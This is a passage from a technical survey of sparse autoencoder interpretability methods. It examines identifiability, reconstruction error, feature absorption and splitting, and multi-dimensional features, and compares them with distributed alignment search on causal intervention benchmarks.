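Dhor and Chen (2026) make the argument more generally in *Intrinsic Structure*. The autoencoder's loss, they note, depends only on one layer's vectors and not on the layers that will use them. They treat passage through the layers as a process in time and approximate it with a single matrix acting on functions of the hidden vector. The matrix's eigenvectors are patterns that pass from one layer to the next with only a change of scale. The eigenvectors of the matrices they estimated for language models don't meet at right angles, whereas principal components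 always do, so the directions that carry the variance can't coincide with those that carry information through the layers.

This result doesn't show that high-variance directions are poor places to intervene. On the task with Mary and John, principal components predicted the effects of removing information better than Dhor and Chen's eigenvectors did.

### Many dictionaries fit the same vectors

Suppose now that a dictionary leaves nothing out. For any invertible matrix M,

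Df = (DM⁻¹)(Mf)

so a dictionary with directions DM⁻¹ and activations Mf rebuilds exactly the same vectors. The reconstruction term can't tell the two apart. Sparsity rules out most choices of M, because Mf usually has many more active entries than f, but it need not leave just one. In the earlier two-neuron example, a dictionary of countries and continents and a dictionary of cities were equally accurate, but only the first let a mask change the country alone.

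Statisticians call this a problem of *identifiability*, meaning whether the data determine what a method is meant to find. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proved that the problem can persist even when the dictionary is fixed. For some dictionaries, every continuous sparse encoder that uses all the latents has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on some inputs. A mask trained with one encoder could then select the wrong latents for the other.

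The theorem concerns some dictionaries and not all of them. Nelson and colleagues also give conditions under which the dictionary and its activations are nearly unique:

- The reconstruction error is low.
- The training vectors cover the space densely.
- Latents that are active together point in sufficiently different directions.
- Latents occur in sufficiently varied combinations.

The condition on combinations is a problem for the questions about cities. It requires two randomly drawn inputs to sometimes share only one latent, and this must hold for each latent. If every French city activates both a France latent and a Europe latent, any two inputs that share France also share Europe, and the condition fails. Yet the test depends on combinations such as Japan with Europe, which the model's ordinary hidden vectors are unlikely to contain. DAS creates such combinations during training and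 learns from the model's resulting answers.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They draw on a theorem about dictionaries in which two different sets of activations, each with at most k active latents, never produce the same vector. If two such dictionaries both perfectly reconstruct a sufficiently varied set of vectors, they must be identical except for the order and scaling of their latents.

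The required variety is enormous, though. For a dictionary of n latents, the theorem uses a set of

k · C(n, k)²

vectors, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents from n. With 16,384 latents and 32 active at a time, that is about 10²⁰⁰ vectors. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Even a unique dictionary might be the wrong one. Principal components are unique, up to sign, whenever the variances along them differ, but in MIB they did slightly worse than SAE latents on city attributes.

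### Differences between training seeds

Researchers can test uniqueness by training the same autoencoder several times from different random starting weights. Song and colleagues cite earlier work in which two standard autoencoders shared as few as 30% of their features. In their own tests, they paired each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other and averaged the absolute cosine similarity of the decoder directions. A score of 1 means the directions agree perfectly.

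Top-k autoencoders with 16,384 latents, trained on the small language model Pythia-160M, reached an agreement of about 0.80. That is far better than the 30% figure suggests, though the two measures aren't directly comparable. Agreement depended heavily on how often a latent was active, averaging 0.96 for the 33 most active latents and 0.51 for the 127 least active. Conclusions about rare concepts are therefore the most likely to depend on the seed.

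Dictionaries trained from different seeds can disagree with each other even when each one closely matches the true features. Song and colleagues also trained dictionaries on artificial data whose true features were known. With 160 latents for 80 true features, the dictionaries scored 0.95 against the true features but only 0.77 against each other. A dictionary with spare latents has several good ways to represent one feature, and different runs learn different ones. With 80 latents for 800 true features, the scores fell to 0.75 against the true features and 0.60 against each other.

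Language models probably resemble the second case more closely, since they likely represent more concepts than a dictionary has latents. Recovery can also be much worse than 0.75 suggests. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features on another artificial data set.

### What reconstruction leaves out

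In the example with a and b, the reconstruction error was b·v, which is a linear function of the hidden vector. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that much of the error in real dictionaries is also linear in the hidden vector. For public Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 dictionaries, they fitted a linear map from hidden vectors to their reconstruction errors. The map explained about half of the error, ranging from 15% to 72% across dictionaries. They interpret this to mean that the dictionaries mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces. If a causal variable lies in one of these subspaces, swapping latents can't change it.

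Wider dictionaries reduced the linear part of the error, but at fixed sparsity the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant in the middle layers. Searching harder for the best activations, with the same decoder directions, barely changed the nonlinear part either. So making dictionaries wider may not be enough.

Engels and colleagues also found that adding either part of the error back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the size of that part. This counts against the strongest version of the variance argument, because if dictionaries tended to drop small but influential components, restoring the error should improve predictions more than its size suggests.

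Researchers have disagreed about whether reconstruction errors are unusually harmful. An early test found that these errors damaged the model's predictions more than random changes of the same length to its hidden vectors. The difference disappeared when later researchers used more realistic changes, in the direction from one real hidden vector to another, so dictionary errors are not unusually harmful on average. But these averages cover ordinary text, and would hardly change if the dictionary lost a variable that matters only for questions about, say, a city's continent.

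Experiments on a specific concept show more clearly what is lost. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether dictionaries help detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. Some requests came with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The standard method, a linear classifier trained on hidden vectors and called a *linear probe*, was almost perfect, even on new data sets with new jailbreaks.

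A probe limited to a single dictionary latent couldn't fit the training examples. Probes using about 20 latents could, but they transferred less well to new kinds of request than the ordinary linear probe did. Training the dictionaries further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Marks, first author on *Sparse Feature Circuits*, objected that this doesn't test whether a dictionary is complete. Even a perfect dictionary might not make sparse probes generalise better, because harmful intent may not depend on just a few concepts.

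Another DeepMind experiment avoids that objection. Smith and colleagues trained probes on the full reconstructions, with no limit on how many latents the probes could use. On a scale where a perfect score is 1, these probes scored 0.002 lower than probes trained on the original vectors when tested on new examples of the kind they were trained on, and 0.048 lower on the new data sets. With the chat-trained dictionaries, the gap on the new data sets was 0.039. The dictionaries had therefore discarded some relevant information, but the effect was small and appeared almost entirely on unfamiliar data. The experiment measures what a classifier can read from the vector, which may differ from what the model uses.

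### Whether better reconstruction gives better interventions

If squared error were a good guide, the dictionaries that reconstruct best should also do best on the causal test. The GPT-2 study seems to support this, since OpenAI's dictionary had the lowest error and the highest score of the four at both layers. The table gives Chaudhary and Geiger's results for swapping a city's country. Only the two Apollo dictionaries were trained partly on the model's output, and the second was also trained on the hidden vectors of later layers.

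| Dictionary | Layer 1: squared error | Layer 1: answers kept | Layer 1: disentangle score | Layer 5: squared error | Layer 5: answers kept | Layer 5: disentangle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 152 | 95% | 73 | 644 | 88% | 70 |
| Bloom | 551 | 56% | 43 | 937 | 77% | 64 |
| Apollo, output | 2,245 | 67% | 54 | 2,353 | 83% | 44 |
| Apollo, output and later layers | 2,130 | 1% | 59 | 2,383 | 84% | 44 |

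At layer 5, the scores follow the error. At layer 1, they don't: the Bloom dictionary had the second-lowest error and the worst score, 11 to 16 points below dictionaries with about four times its error. The share of answers kept doesn't follow the error either. (The 1% is hard to explain, because swaps with the same dictionary produced the right country 86% of the time. It may reflect a problem with that measurement.)

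The Apollo dictionaries weren't trained to minimise squared error at this layer, so the fairest comparison is between the OpenAI and Bloom dictionaries, where the one that reconstructed better scored higher both times. This fits the variance argument, because a smaller error leaves less room for an important component to be missing. But the variance argument can't easily explain why the OpenAI dictionary fell so far short of DAS at layer 1 while keeping 95% of the answers. Either the dictionary divided the information badly, as the identifiability argument predicts, or the mask failed to find the right latents.

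Comparing four dictionaries with different designs isn't enough to establish how well reconstruction predicts causal effect. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (Kendiukhov, 2026) compared 15 dictionaries of a single design for AION-1, a transformer that estimates properties of galaxies from images and other survey data. One of the model's inputs is a mask showing where the survey's software detected an object. Moving the mask by 25 pixels cut the model's brightness estimate by 79%, although the image stayed the same.

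Kendiukhov tried to undo this damage by adding a vector to the hidden states in a middle layer. For each dictionary, the vector came from the latents that responded most strongly to the mask's position. The score was the share of the lost brightness that the intervention restored. All the added vectors had the same length, so no dictionary could score higher by making a larger change.

The main dictionary, with 8,192 latents and 32 active at a time, left only 3.2% of the variance unexplained, compared with 24.2% for a reconstruction from 32 principal components. Yet its direction restored only 32% of the lost brightness, while the difference between the average vector with the mask in the right place and the average with it in the wrong place restored 64%. The directions from the 15 dictionaries restored from 26% to 75%, and 13 of them did worse than the difference in averages. A random direction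 restored 13%.

The nine dictionaries with 32 active latents show the effect of the random seed:

| Latents in the dictionary | Variance unexplained, by seed | Brightness restored, by seed |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 4.9%, 4.9%, 4.9% | 63%, 64%, 46% |
| 8,192 | 3.2%, 3.2%, 3.1% | 32%, 26%, 34% |
| 32,768 | 4.8%, 4.8%, 5.1% | 54%, 70%, 52% |

The three smallest dictionaries reconstruct equally well but differ by up to 18 points in causal effect. The medium-sized ones reconstruct best and have the least effect. Across all 15 dictionaries, worse reconstruction goes with slightly better recovery, but the correlation between unexplained variance and recovery (about +0.33) is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few dictionaries.

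This is good evidence that a low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee useful latents, but the result may not carry over to the tests of DAS. Kendiukhov added directions instead of swapping values between inputs, and chose latents by their activations instead of training a mask on their effects. A trained mask might have found better latents in the same dictionaries. Some of the difference between seeds also comes from hardware randomness. The Gemma-2 dictionaries scored on SAEBench varied much less from seed to seed.

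The astronomy result is also evidence against the variance argument in one respect. Principal-component directions restored 68 to 73% of the brightness, more than all but two of the dictionaries. Principal components rank directions purely by variance, so intervening on high-variance directions worked well in this model. Most of the dictionaries evidently did worse for some reason other than a preference for high variance.

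Features also may not need to learn from the model's output to work well, given how close Shafran and colleagues' mixture of factor analyzers came to DAS. Its training maximises likelihood, which measures an error relative to the spread expected in that direction, so losing a small component can still incur a large penalty. The mixture's success is therefore compatible with the case against squared error, but it suggests that fitting the hidden vectors better could close much of the gap with supervised methods.

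## The case that sparsity splits and absorbs related concepts

A dictionary can rebuild every hidden vector perfectly and still fail the causal test, because storing related concepts in one latent lowers the sparsity penalty. If the latent for "Paris" also encodes that Paris is in Europe, no swap of latents can change the continent and keep the country. Theory predicts this fault, and researchers regularly find it in real dictionaries. It is less clear whether the fault causes much of the gap with DAS, since a 2026 method removed about two thirds of the measured fault but its dictionaries did no better on RAVEL.

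### Splitting, absorption and composition

Bricken and colleagues described the first sign of the problem, *feature splitting*, in 2023. A small dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. Larger dictionaries instead had separate latents for the digits in base64, the letters in base64, and base64 that encodes ASCII characters. This is surprising because a larger dictionary has room to keep the general latent and add the specific ones.

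In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) described a related fault called *feature absorption*. They studied it using the first letters of words, where the right answer is always known. A latent might activate on nearly every word that starts with S but not on "short", because a latent for the word "short" encodes its first letter instead. They found feature absorption in hundreds of dictionaries.

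In *feature composition*, one latent stands for a combination of independent concepts, such as "red triangle", where separate latents for "red" and "triangle" would do. In the earlier two-neuron example, the dictionary with one latent for Paris and one for Tokyo is an extreme case. Absorption instead requires one concept to imply the other, as being Paris implies being in Europe.

### Why absorption lowers the penalty

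Let e be the direction for "in Europe" and p the direction for "Paris", both of length 1 and at right angles. The hidden vector for Paris is e + p. Two dictionaries can rebuild it exactly, but they differ in the number of active latents (L0) and the sum of the activations (L1).

| Latents active on Paris | L0 | L1 | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Europe" along e, "Paris" along p | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | e + p |
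| "Paris" along (e + p)/√2 | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 | e + p |

The merged latent has a lower sparsity penalty by both measures. Its direction has length 1 and e + p has length √2, so its activation is √2.

The dictionary still needs a Europe latent for other cities, so the encoder has to switch that latent off for Paris. An encoder row equal to e − p does this, because it gives (e − p)·(e + p) = 0 on Paris and 1 on another European city, e + q. *A is for Absorption* found this arrangement in a toy autoencoder with four features and four latents. The general latent's encoder row had a negative component along the specific feature, and the specific latent's decoder direction combined both features. Top-k autoencoders also showed absorption. Partial absorption appeared when the features varied in strength, or when the specific feature sometimes occurred without the general one.

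Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, work out what partial absorption costs. If the Paris latent takes over a share α of the Europe component, the activations on Paris sum to

(1 − α) + √(α² + 1)

The L1 penalty is 2 at α = 0, 1.62 at α = 0.5 and 1.41 at α = 1. Because it keeps falling as α rises, it favours full absorption from any starting point. A top-k autoencoder benefits only at α = 1, when the Europe latent switches off completely and frees one of the k places for another latent.

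### What happens to a continent swap

Suppose the source input is Tokyo, with hidden vector a + t, where a represents "in Asia" and t represents "Tokyo". The later layers find the continent by comparing the components along e and a, and the country by comparing those along p and t. An intervention on the continent should change Paris's hidden vector to a + p, which represents a city in both Asia and France.

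If the dictionary has absorbed both continent features into its city latents, its Europe and Asia latents do not activate on Paris or Tokyo. Its Paris latent points along e + p, and its Tokyo latent points along a + t.

| What the intervention swaps | Vector after the swap | Continent | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe and Asia latents | e + p | Europe | France |
| Paris latent | 0 | undecided | undecided |
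| Tokyo latent | e + p + a + t | undecided | undecided |
| Paris and Tokyo latents | a + t | Asia | Japan |
| Subspace spanned by e and a | a + p | Asia | France |

No other mask helps, because adding the Europe and Asia latents to any row changes nothing. A fractional mask also fails, because any change to the Paris latent changes e and p by equal amounts. DAS can succeed because it works on the hidden vector and doesn't need any latent to be active.

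The dictionary contains the directions e and a as the decoder directions of its Europe and Asia latents. The right edit would set the Europe latent to −1 and the Asia latent to +1, but an interchange intervention only copies activations from Tokyo, where both are zero. Chaudhary and Geiger point out that a dictionary spanning the DAS subspace could match DAS's score, but this example shows that the latents must also be active on the right inputs.

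### What a mask can repair

Splitting can be much less harmful than absorption. Suppose a dictionary divides "Europe" into one latent for western cities and another for eastern cities, both pointing along e. A mask that selects both works as well as one that selects a single Europe latent. But the mask has to find every piece, and it has no reason to select one that never appears in the training pairs. Splitting therefore makes a mask need more examples and generalise less well to new cities, but it preserves the separation between continent and country, which absorption destroys and more training data for the mask can't restore.

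Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) model both splitting and absorption in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*. In their model of splitting, the pieces share one decoder direction and divide the inputs between them. In their model of absorption, the general latent is off wherever the specific one is on, and the specific latent carries both contributions there. They also prove that the usual measures of whether two latents match can disagree completely, because two latents can have identical decoder directions and never be active together.

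Their activation measure can easily miss absorption. Suppose Paris accounts for 4% of a Europe latent's total squared activation, and a second dictionary has the same latent except that it doesn't activate on Paris. The decoder directions are identical, and the activation similarity is √0.96, or about 0.98. By either measure these are practically the same latent, yet only the first can change the continent the model gives for Paris. High agreement between dictionaries, which Song and colleagues measured by decoder direction, is therefore compatible with absorption.

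The sparsity penalty favours the harmful arrangement. Two latents that share the direction e and divide the cities between them incur the same penalty as one latent, because only one is active at a time, with the same activation. Splitting lowers the penalty only if each latent also carries content that would otherwise need its own latent. For example, a dictionary can lower the penalty with latents for "French city" and "German city" that each carry both country and continent. Researchers would call this splitting, but a mask that selects all these latents changes the country along with the continent.

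Real cases are probably milder than the example with e and p. Jin and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which split latents pointed in much the same direction as the general latent they came from. If the shared content dominates, a swap of the piece carries less of the specific content with it. (A concept that occupies several dimensions can also end up spread over many latents, for reasons unrelated to hierarchy.)

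### Which dictionaries the objective prefers

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that absorption follows from the training objective, so better optimisation would not remove it. When the objective is squared error plus an L1 penalty, an optimal dictionary cannot contain a latent that is active only when another is active, unless the two point in the same direction. A dictionary with separate "dog" and "labrador" latents, both active on every labrador, can therefore always be changed slightly to lower the loss.

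The objective instead favours categories that exclude one another. One solution is a latent for each breed, which is splitting. Another is separate latents for some breeds and one for "dog, but none of those breeds", which is absorption. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a kind of splitting.

This theory assumes an ideal encoder, and its conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Real dictionaries seem to satisfy them anyway. For a dictionary trained on a middle layer of GPT-2 small, Dorrell checked 14 million pairs of latents and found no violations on the kind of text used in training, but did find some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. On French text, for example, a latent for French loan words was active whenever a certain grammatical latent was. So two latents can have a parent-child relation on new data even though the objective removes such pairs on the training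 data.

Wider dictionaries make splitting and absorption worse. Whenever two latents are active on a vector, a single latent pointing along that vector would rebuild it with a smaller total activation. Dorrell shows that, with no limit on width, some optimal dictionary has at most one active latent per vector. *SAEBench* found a similar tendency in practice, with absorption worsening in all seven designs tested as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, though only slightly in one. Engels and colleagues had found that widening a dictionary reduces the linear part of its reconstruction error, so the same change that recovers missing information also worsens absorption.

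*SAEBench* also found that RAVEL scores rose with the number of active latents and were best above 400, well outside the usual range of 20 to 200. It attributes this to sparser dictionaries having to pack several concepts into each active latent. But denser dictionaries also reconstruct better, and *SAEBench* discards the reconstruction error when it runs RAVEL, so the previous explanation of the gap fits the trend just as well.

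### Dictionaries that keep concepts apart

Several new designs change the objective so that absorption no longer pays.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) introduces **Matryoshka autoencoders**, which put the latents in a fixed order and train several nested dictionaries at once. The first might contain the first 2,000 latents, the next the first 8,000, and so on, and each has to reconstruct the hidden vector by itself. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the Europe latent but not the Paris latent. On Paris, its squared error is 1 if the Europe latent is active and 2 if it is inactive, so training now favors keeping it active. In a toy model with known features, the ordinary autoencoder's general latent was inactive whenever a specific one was active, and the Matryoshka version avoided this. The method works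 only if the general latent enters in a smaller dictionary than the specific one, because latents that enter in the same dictionary can still absorb one another. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't make separate training runs learn the same latents, and that the extra reconstructions take more computation.

OrtSAE penalises decoder directions that are too similar. In the example, the separate directions e and p have a cosine similarity of 0, while the merged direction has a similarity of 0.71 with e.

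C²R, the method of Jin and colleagues, computes a penalty over a whole batch of tokens. It pairs each latent with the one whose decoder direction is most similar, treats each latent's activations across the batch as a vector, and adds the lengths of the two vectors. It then multiplies the sum by the squared cosine similarity of the decoder directions, so unrelated latents incur no penalty. For example, a batch might contain 4 tokens for Paris and 96 for other European cities, each with a Europe component of 1.

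| Arrangement | Sum of activations | Sum of lengths | Squared similarity | C²R penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 100 + 4 = 104 | √100 + √4 = 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Absorbed | 96 + 4√2 ≈ 101.7 | √96 + √8 ≈ 12.6 | 0.5 | 6.3 |

The ordinary L1 penalty favors absorption, while both parts of the new penalty favor separation. However, when absorption is slight, the sum of lengths doesn't always favor separation. Jin and colleagues prove that more absorption increases this sum only under a certain condition, which held for 88% of the absorbing pairs they examined.

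*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) assigns specific latents to general ones as children during training and lets a child be active only when its parent is. If "Paris" is a child of "Europe", the Europe latent must be active whenever the Paris latent is, but any activation above zero is enough. In one Tree SAE dictionary, a latent for time words had a child that responded to "Republican" and "Democrat", on which the parent was only weakly active. On GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs came close to Matryoshka autoencoders on absorption and splitting and reconstructed better, but the main results include no RAVEL score.

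Jin and colleagues compared the other three designs with an ordinary top-k dictionary whose limit on active latents applies across a whole batch. Each dictionary had 65,536 latents, with an average of 100 active at a time, on layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B. The figures are averages over five training runs.

| Dictionary | Absorption | Latents per letter | Similarity to nearest latent | Output preserved |
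|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.191 | 1.10 | 0.33 | 0.9621 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 1.07 | 0.19 | 0.9597 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 1.06 | 0.10 | 0.9615 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 1.04 | 0.10 | 0.9628 |

The absorption score is roughly the share of information about a word's first letter that is in latents other than the main ones for that letter. The third column measures splitting, and the fourth is their measure of composition. The last column compares the model's output with and without the reconstruction, and a score of 1 is a perfect match.

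All three designs greatly reduce absorption. Jin and colleagues prefer C²R to the Matryoshka design because C²R preserves the model's output better, but the difference is only 0.003. The evidence on splitting is weak. An average of 1.04 means that about one letter in 26 needed a second latent, so the ordinary dictionary had little splitting to remove, and its range across runs overlaps with C²R's. Absorption also varies a lot between models. It was 0.147 in an ordinary dictionary for Llama-3 8B but only 0.007 in one for Qwen3-8B.

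### Less absorption, the same RAVEL score

The C²R dictionary has a third as much absorption as the ordinary dictionary, but Jin and colleagues found that the two had comparable RAVEL scores across four levels of sparsity. They present this as good news, since the new penalty did no harm. But the result counts against the claim that absorption is a major reason masked latents fail, because if that were true, C²R should have done clearly better on interventions.

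The test seems sensitive enough to register an improvement. Jin and colleagues used the version of RAVEL in *SAEBench*, which Chanin (2026) audited in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* This version covers the country, continent and language of cities, and the birth country, field and gender of Nobel laureates. It trains a mask on 7,000 examples, with the same kind of two-part loss as multi-task DAS. Chanin ran it five times on a public dictionary of about the same width, for the same model and layer. The disentangle score averaged 0.706, and a difference of 0.004 between two dictionaries was enough to be reliable. A similar dictionary with scrambled decoder directions scored only 0.29, which shows that the score depends on what the latents write into the hidden vector.

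There was also plenty of room to improve, since *SAEBench* reports a score of 0.87 for a version of DAS trained jointly with a mask, about 16 points above Chanin's average. If absorption caused half of that gap, and removing two thirds of the absorption removed two thirds of its effect, C²R should have gained about 5 points. Retraining adds more noise than rerunning the test does. The earlier standard deviation of 0.9 points across five seeds implies that two single runs have to differ by about 2.5 points before the design is the likely reason. A gain of 5 points would have been visible, but if absorption caused a quarter of the gap, the expected gain would be just under 3 points, which a comparison of single runs could miss.

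The two halves of the score are less informative than their average. Chanin found that differences in one half, the rate of changing the target attribute, are reliable only when they reach 0.075, because reruns that do better on one half tend to do worse on the other.

A better defence of the absorption argument is that Jin and colleagues measured absorption on first letters, while RAVEL covers cities and laureates, so nobody has shown that C²R stopped a Paris latent from absorbing "in Europe". However, C²R's penalty applies to the whole dictionary, and the similarity between neighbouring latents fell from 0.33 to 0.10 overall, so it would be odd if the penalty reduced absorption only for spelling. RAVEL should also be sensitive to absorption, because it uses the 500 entities the model knows best. These are the most likely to have their own latents, and a latent for Marie Curie could absorb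 her gender, field and birth country.

The Matryoshka results suggest the opposite. In *SAEBench*, Matryoshka dictionaries had the best RAVEL scores and the least absorption of the seven designs. This could mean that absorption has to fall further than C²R brings it before interventions improve. But Matryoshka training also changes which concepts get latents, because it forces a small set of early latents to represent every input. Those general latents may help a mask whether or not absorption was the obstacle. Comparing dictionaries that differ in little besides their absorption on the RAVEL attributes would help settle this.

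Jin and colleagues do report gains on two other causal tests in *SAEBench*, which switch latents off and measure the effect on separate classifiers. These gains are weak evidence, because Chanin found that scores on both tests could fall as a dictionary's training continued. On artificial data, a perfect dictionary scored lower on one of the tests than 11 of 35 trained ones.

Absorption also doesn't fully explain the gap in MIB. Neurons and principal components have no sparsity penalty, so they can't absorb anything in this sense, yet DAS beats them too. At most, absorption explains why dictionaries fail to improve on those simpler features. In GPT-2 small, swapping a city's country with the best dictionary often changed its continent as well. This looks like absorption, but masked neurons produced the same pattern.

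Composition could contribute to MIB's largest gap, which is on the position of the right answer, even though this case involves no strict hierarchy like that of Paris and Europe. In ordinary text, multiple-choice options almost always run A, B, C, D, so "second option" and "letter B" nearly always occur together, and representing both with one latent is sparser than using two. MIB's questions separate them by using other letters. Training on ordinary text may never have pushed a dictionary to separate them, although no one has yet checked whether its latents merge the two.

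## The case that variables occupy several dimensions

DAS can learn a subspace of any width, whereas each latent in a sparse autoencoder has a single direction. If a variable such as the day of the week takes up two dimensions of the hidden vector, DAS can swap both together, but a dictionary has to represent it with separate latents. There is good evidence that some variables take up several dimensions and that dictionaries split them across latents. It is less clear that this splitting makes dictionaries perform much worse on the causal test, because a mask can select all of those latents at once.

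### Days of the week on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that the hidden vectors for the days of the week form a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, as do those for the months. They also found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to compute, for example, which day comes two days after Monday.

If a model represents the days of the week on a circle, swapping along one direction does not work for every pair of days. If Monday is at (1, 0) and each later day is about 51 degrees further round, Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Saturday is at (−0.22, −0.97). If the later layers output the nearest day, replacing only Tuesday's first coordinate with Saturday's gives (−0.22, 0.78), and the output is Wednesday. Replacing only the second gives (0.62, −0.97), and the output is Sunday. Replacing both gives Saturday.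 No other single direction works for every pair either, because the swap always keeps the base day's position along the perpendicular axis. DAS therefore needs a two-dimensional subspace (k = 2).

Variables that aren't circular can also need several dimensions. The points for n different values can span up to n − 1 dimensions, so a variable for the six continents could take up five.

A *feature manifold* is a curved, low-dimensional set of points, like the circle of days. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found such shapes in Llama-3.1 8B for ages, temperatures, dates and colours. When they gradually moved a hidden vector from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's answer probabilities also changed smoothly.

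### How many directions a dictionary needs

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved a lower bound on the number of directions a dictionary needs to cover one such feature. The bound uses five quantities:

- d is the number of dimensions of the feature's subspace, which is 2 for a circle.
- t is the length of the feature's part of the hidden vector, such as the radius of the circle.
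- k is the largest number of latents that may be active at once, and is smaller than d.
- ε is the largest error allowed, measured as the distance from a point of the feature to the nearest combination of k directions.
- N is the number of directions in the dictionary.

The theorem states that

N ≥ C · (t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

where C is a positive constant that doesn't depend on ε. It assumes that the feature fills at least a small patch of its subspace, so that every direction within some angle ρ of a central direction occurs. The bound holds when ε is below t·sin ρ, and C depends on d, k and ρ.

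The proof compares areas. Any k directions span a flat slice of the subspace, and the points of length t within ε of that slice form a thin band. The band's share of all points of length t is at most proportional to (ε/t)^(d−k). There are at most k·Nᵏ ways to choose the active directions from a dictionary of N, and the bands for these choices must together cover the patch. So Nᵏ must be at least proportional to (t/ε)^(d−k), and taking the k-th root gives the theorem.

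For a circle with one active latent, the number of directions needed can be calculated exactly. At 10% error (ε/t = 0.1), a direction covers every point within 5.74 degrees of it. If activations can be negative, the same direction also covers the opposite side of the circle, for a total of about 23 degrees, so covering all 360 degrees takes 16 directions. Activations in an ordinary sparse autoencoder can't be negative, so it needs 32. At 1% error, the numbers rise to 158 and 315.

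With two active latents, a dictionary can reconstruct every point on the circle exactly. Two directions are enough if activations can be negative. Otherwise, three directions 120 degrees apart are enough, because every point lies between two of them.

The bound grows much faster in higher dimensions. Mueller and colleagues used a 16-dimensional subspace for the position of a multiple-choice answer. For a feature that fills all 16 dimensions, the table shows how much the bound grows each time the allowed error falls to a tenth.

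| Latents active at once (k) | Exponent (d−k)/k | Growth of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 10¹⁵ times |
| 2 | 7 | 10 million times |
| 4 | 3 | 1,000 times |
| 8 | 1 | 10 times |
| 16 | Not applicable | None, since 16 signed directions are exact |

The theorem's conditions rarely hold in the comparisons with DAS, so these numbers are weaker evidence against sparse dictionaries than they look. Dalili and Mahdavi extend the bound to hidden vectors that contain several features at once, but k then counts all the active latents, not only those for one feature. For a dictionary with 100 active latents, like those Jin and colleagues compared, the extended bound therefore applies only to features with more than 100 dimensions. The patch condition also fails for continents and answer positions, because they have only a few values. A dictionary with one direction per value can represent them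 without error, however many dimensions they span.

In an experiment by Dalili and Mahdavi on artificial data, dictionaries spread a feature over far more latents than it needed, but only when too few latents could be active at once for the features present. They built vectors from known features of 1 to 16 dimensions, with four of 256 features present at a time, and trained top-k dictionaries with 4,096 latents. With 64 active latents, a 16-dimensional feature took about 32 latents, or two per dimension, as one would expect if each dimension needs one latent for positive values and one for negative values. With 32 active latents, such a feature was spread over 647 latents, which together explained 47% of its variance, compared with 93% in the first case. Four-dimensional features took about eight latents in both cases.

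### Why the penalty adds directions anyway

Dalili and Mahdavi's second result is that adding another direction in a feature's subspace lowers the L1-penalised loss, even when the dictionary already contains a full basis for that subspace. This result doesn't depend on a tight budget.

Take a two-dimensional feature with basis directions along the axes, and let the hidden vector be (0.71, 0.71), which has length 1. Their loss is

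½||h − Da||² + λ||a||₁

where a is the list of activations. With λ = 0.1, the best activations are 0.61 on each axis, and the loss is 0.131. If the dictionary also has a latent along the diagonal, that latent can represent the vector by itself with an activation of 0.9, and the loss falls to 0.095. The new latent does nothing for vectors that lie on an axis, but it does no harm there either, since it can stay inactive.

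More generally, let c be the coordinates of the new direction in the old basis. Because the direction has length 1, the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates, ||c||₁, exceeds 1 unless it is one of the basis directions. The average loss falls by at least

(λ²/2) · (||c||₁ − 1)² · P

where P is the probability that every basis latent is active and that the vector's coordinates have the same signs as the nonzero ones in c. The result assumes that the feature is spread evenly over all directions in its subspace, that λ is small enough for P to be positive, and that the activations are the best possible for each input. It doesn't cover top-k dictionaries, which have no L1 penalty.

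The saving shrinks quickly as a dictionary grows. For a circle of radius 1 that evenly spaced latents rebuild exactly, the average sum of activations is 1.27 with 4 latents, 1.05 with 8 and 1.01 with 24, and it can't go below 1. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained dictionaries of these three sizes on a circle and found that the extra latents reduced the loss slightly, with each active on a smaller arc. They warn that a dictionary could use latents this way and leave fewer for rarer features. But going from 8 latents to 24 lowers the sum by only 0.04, so a dictionary with other concepts left to learn may reduce its loss more by using the latents for those.

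### How real dictionaries cover days and years

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways a dictionary can represent a manifold. In *capture*, a small fixed group of latents spans the whole subspace and is active on every point. In *shattering*, each latent covers its own region and few are active together. In *dilution*, which falls between the two, many overlapping latents are active at once and no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

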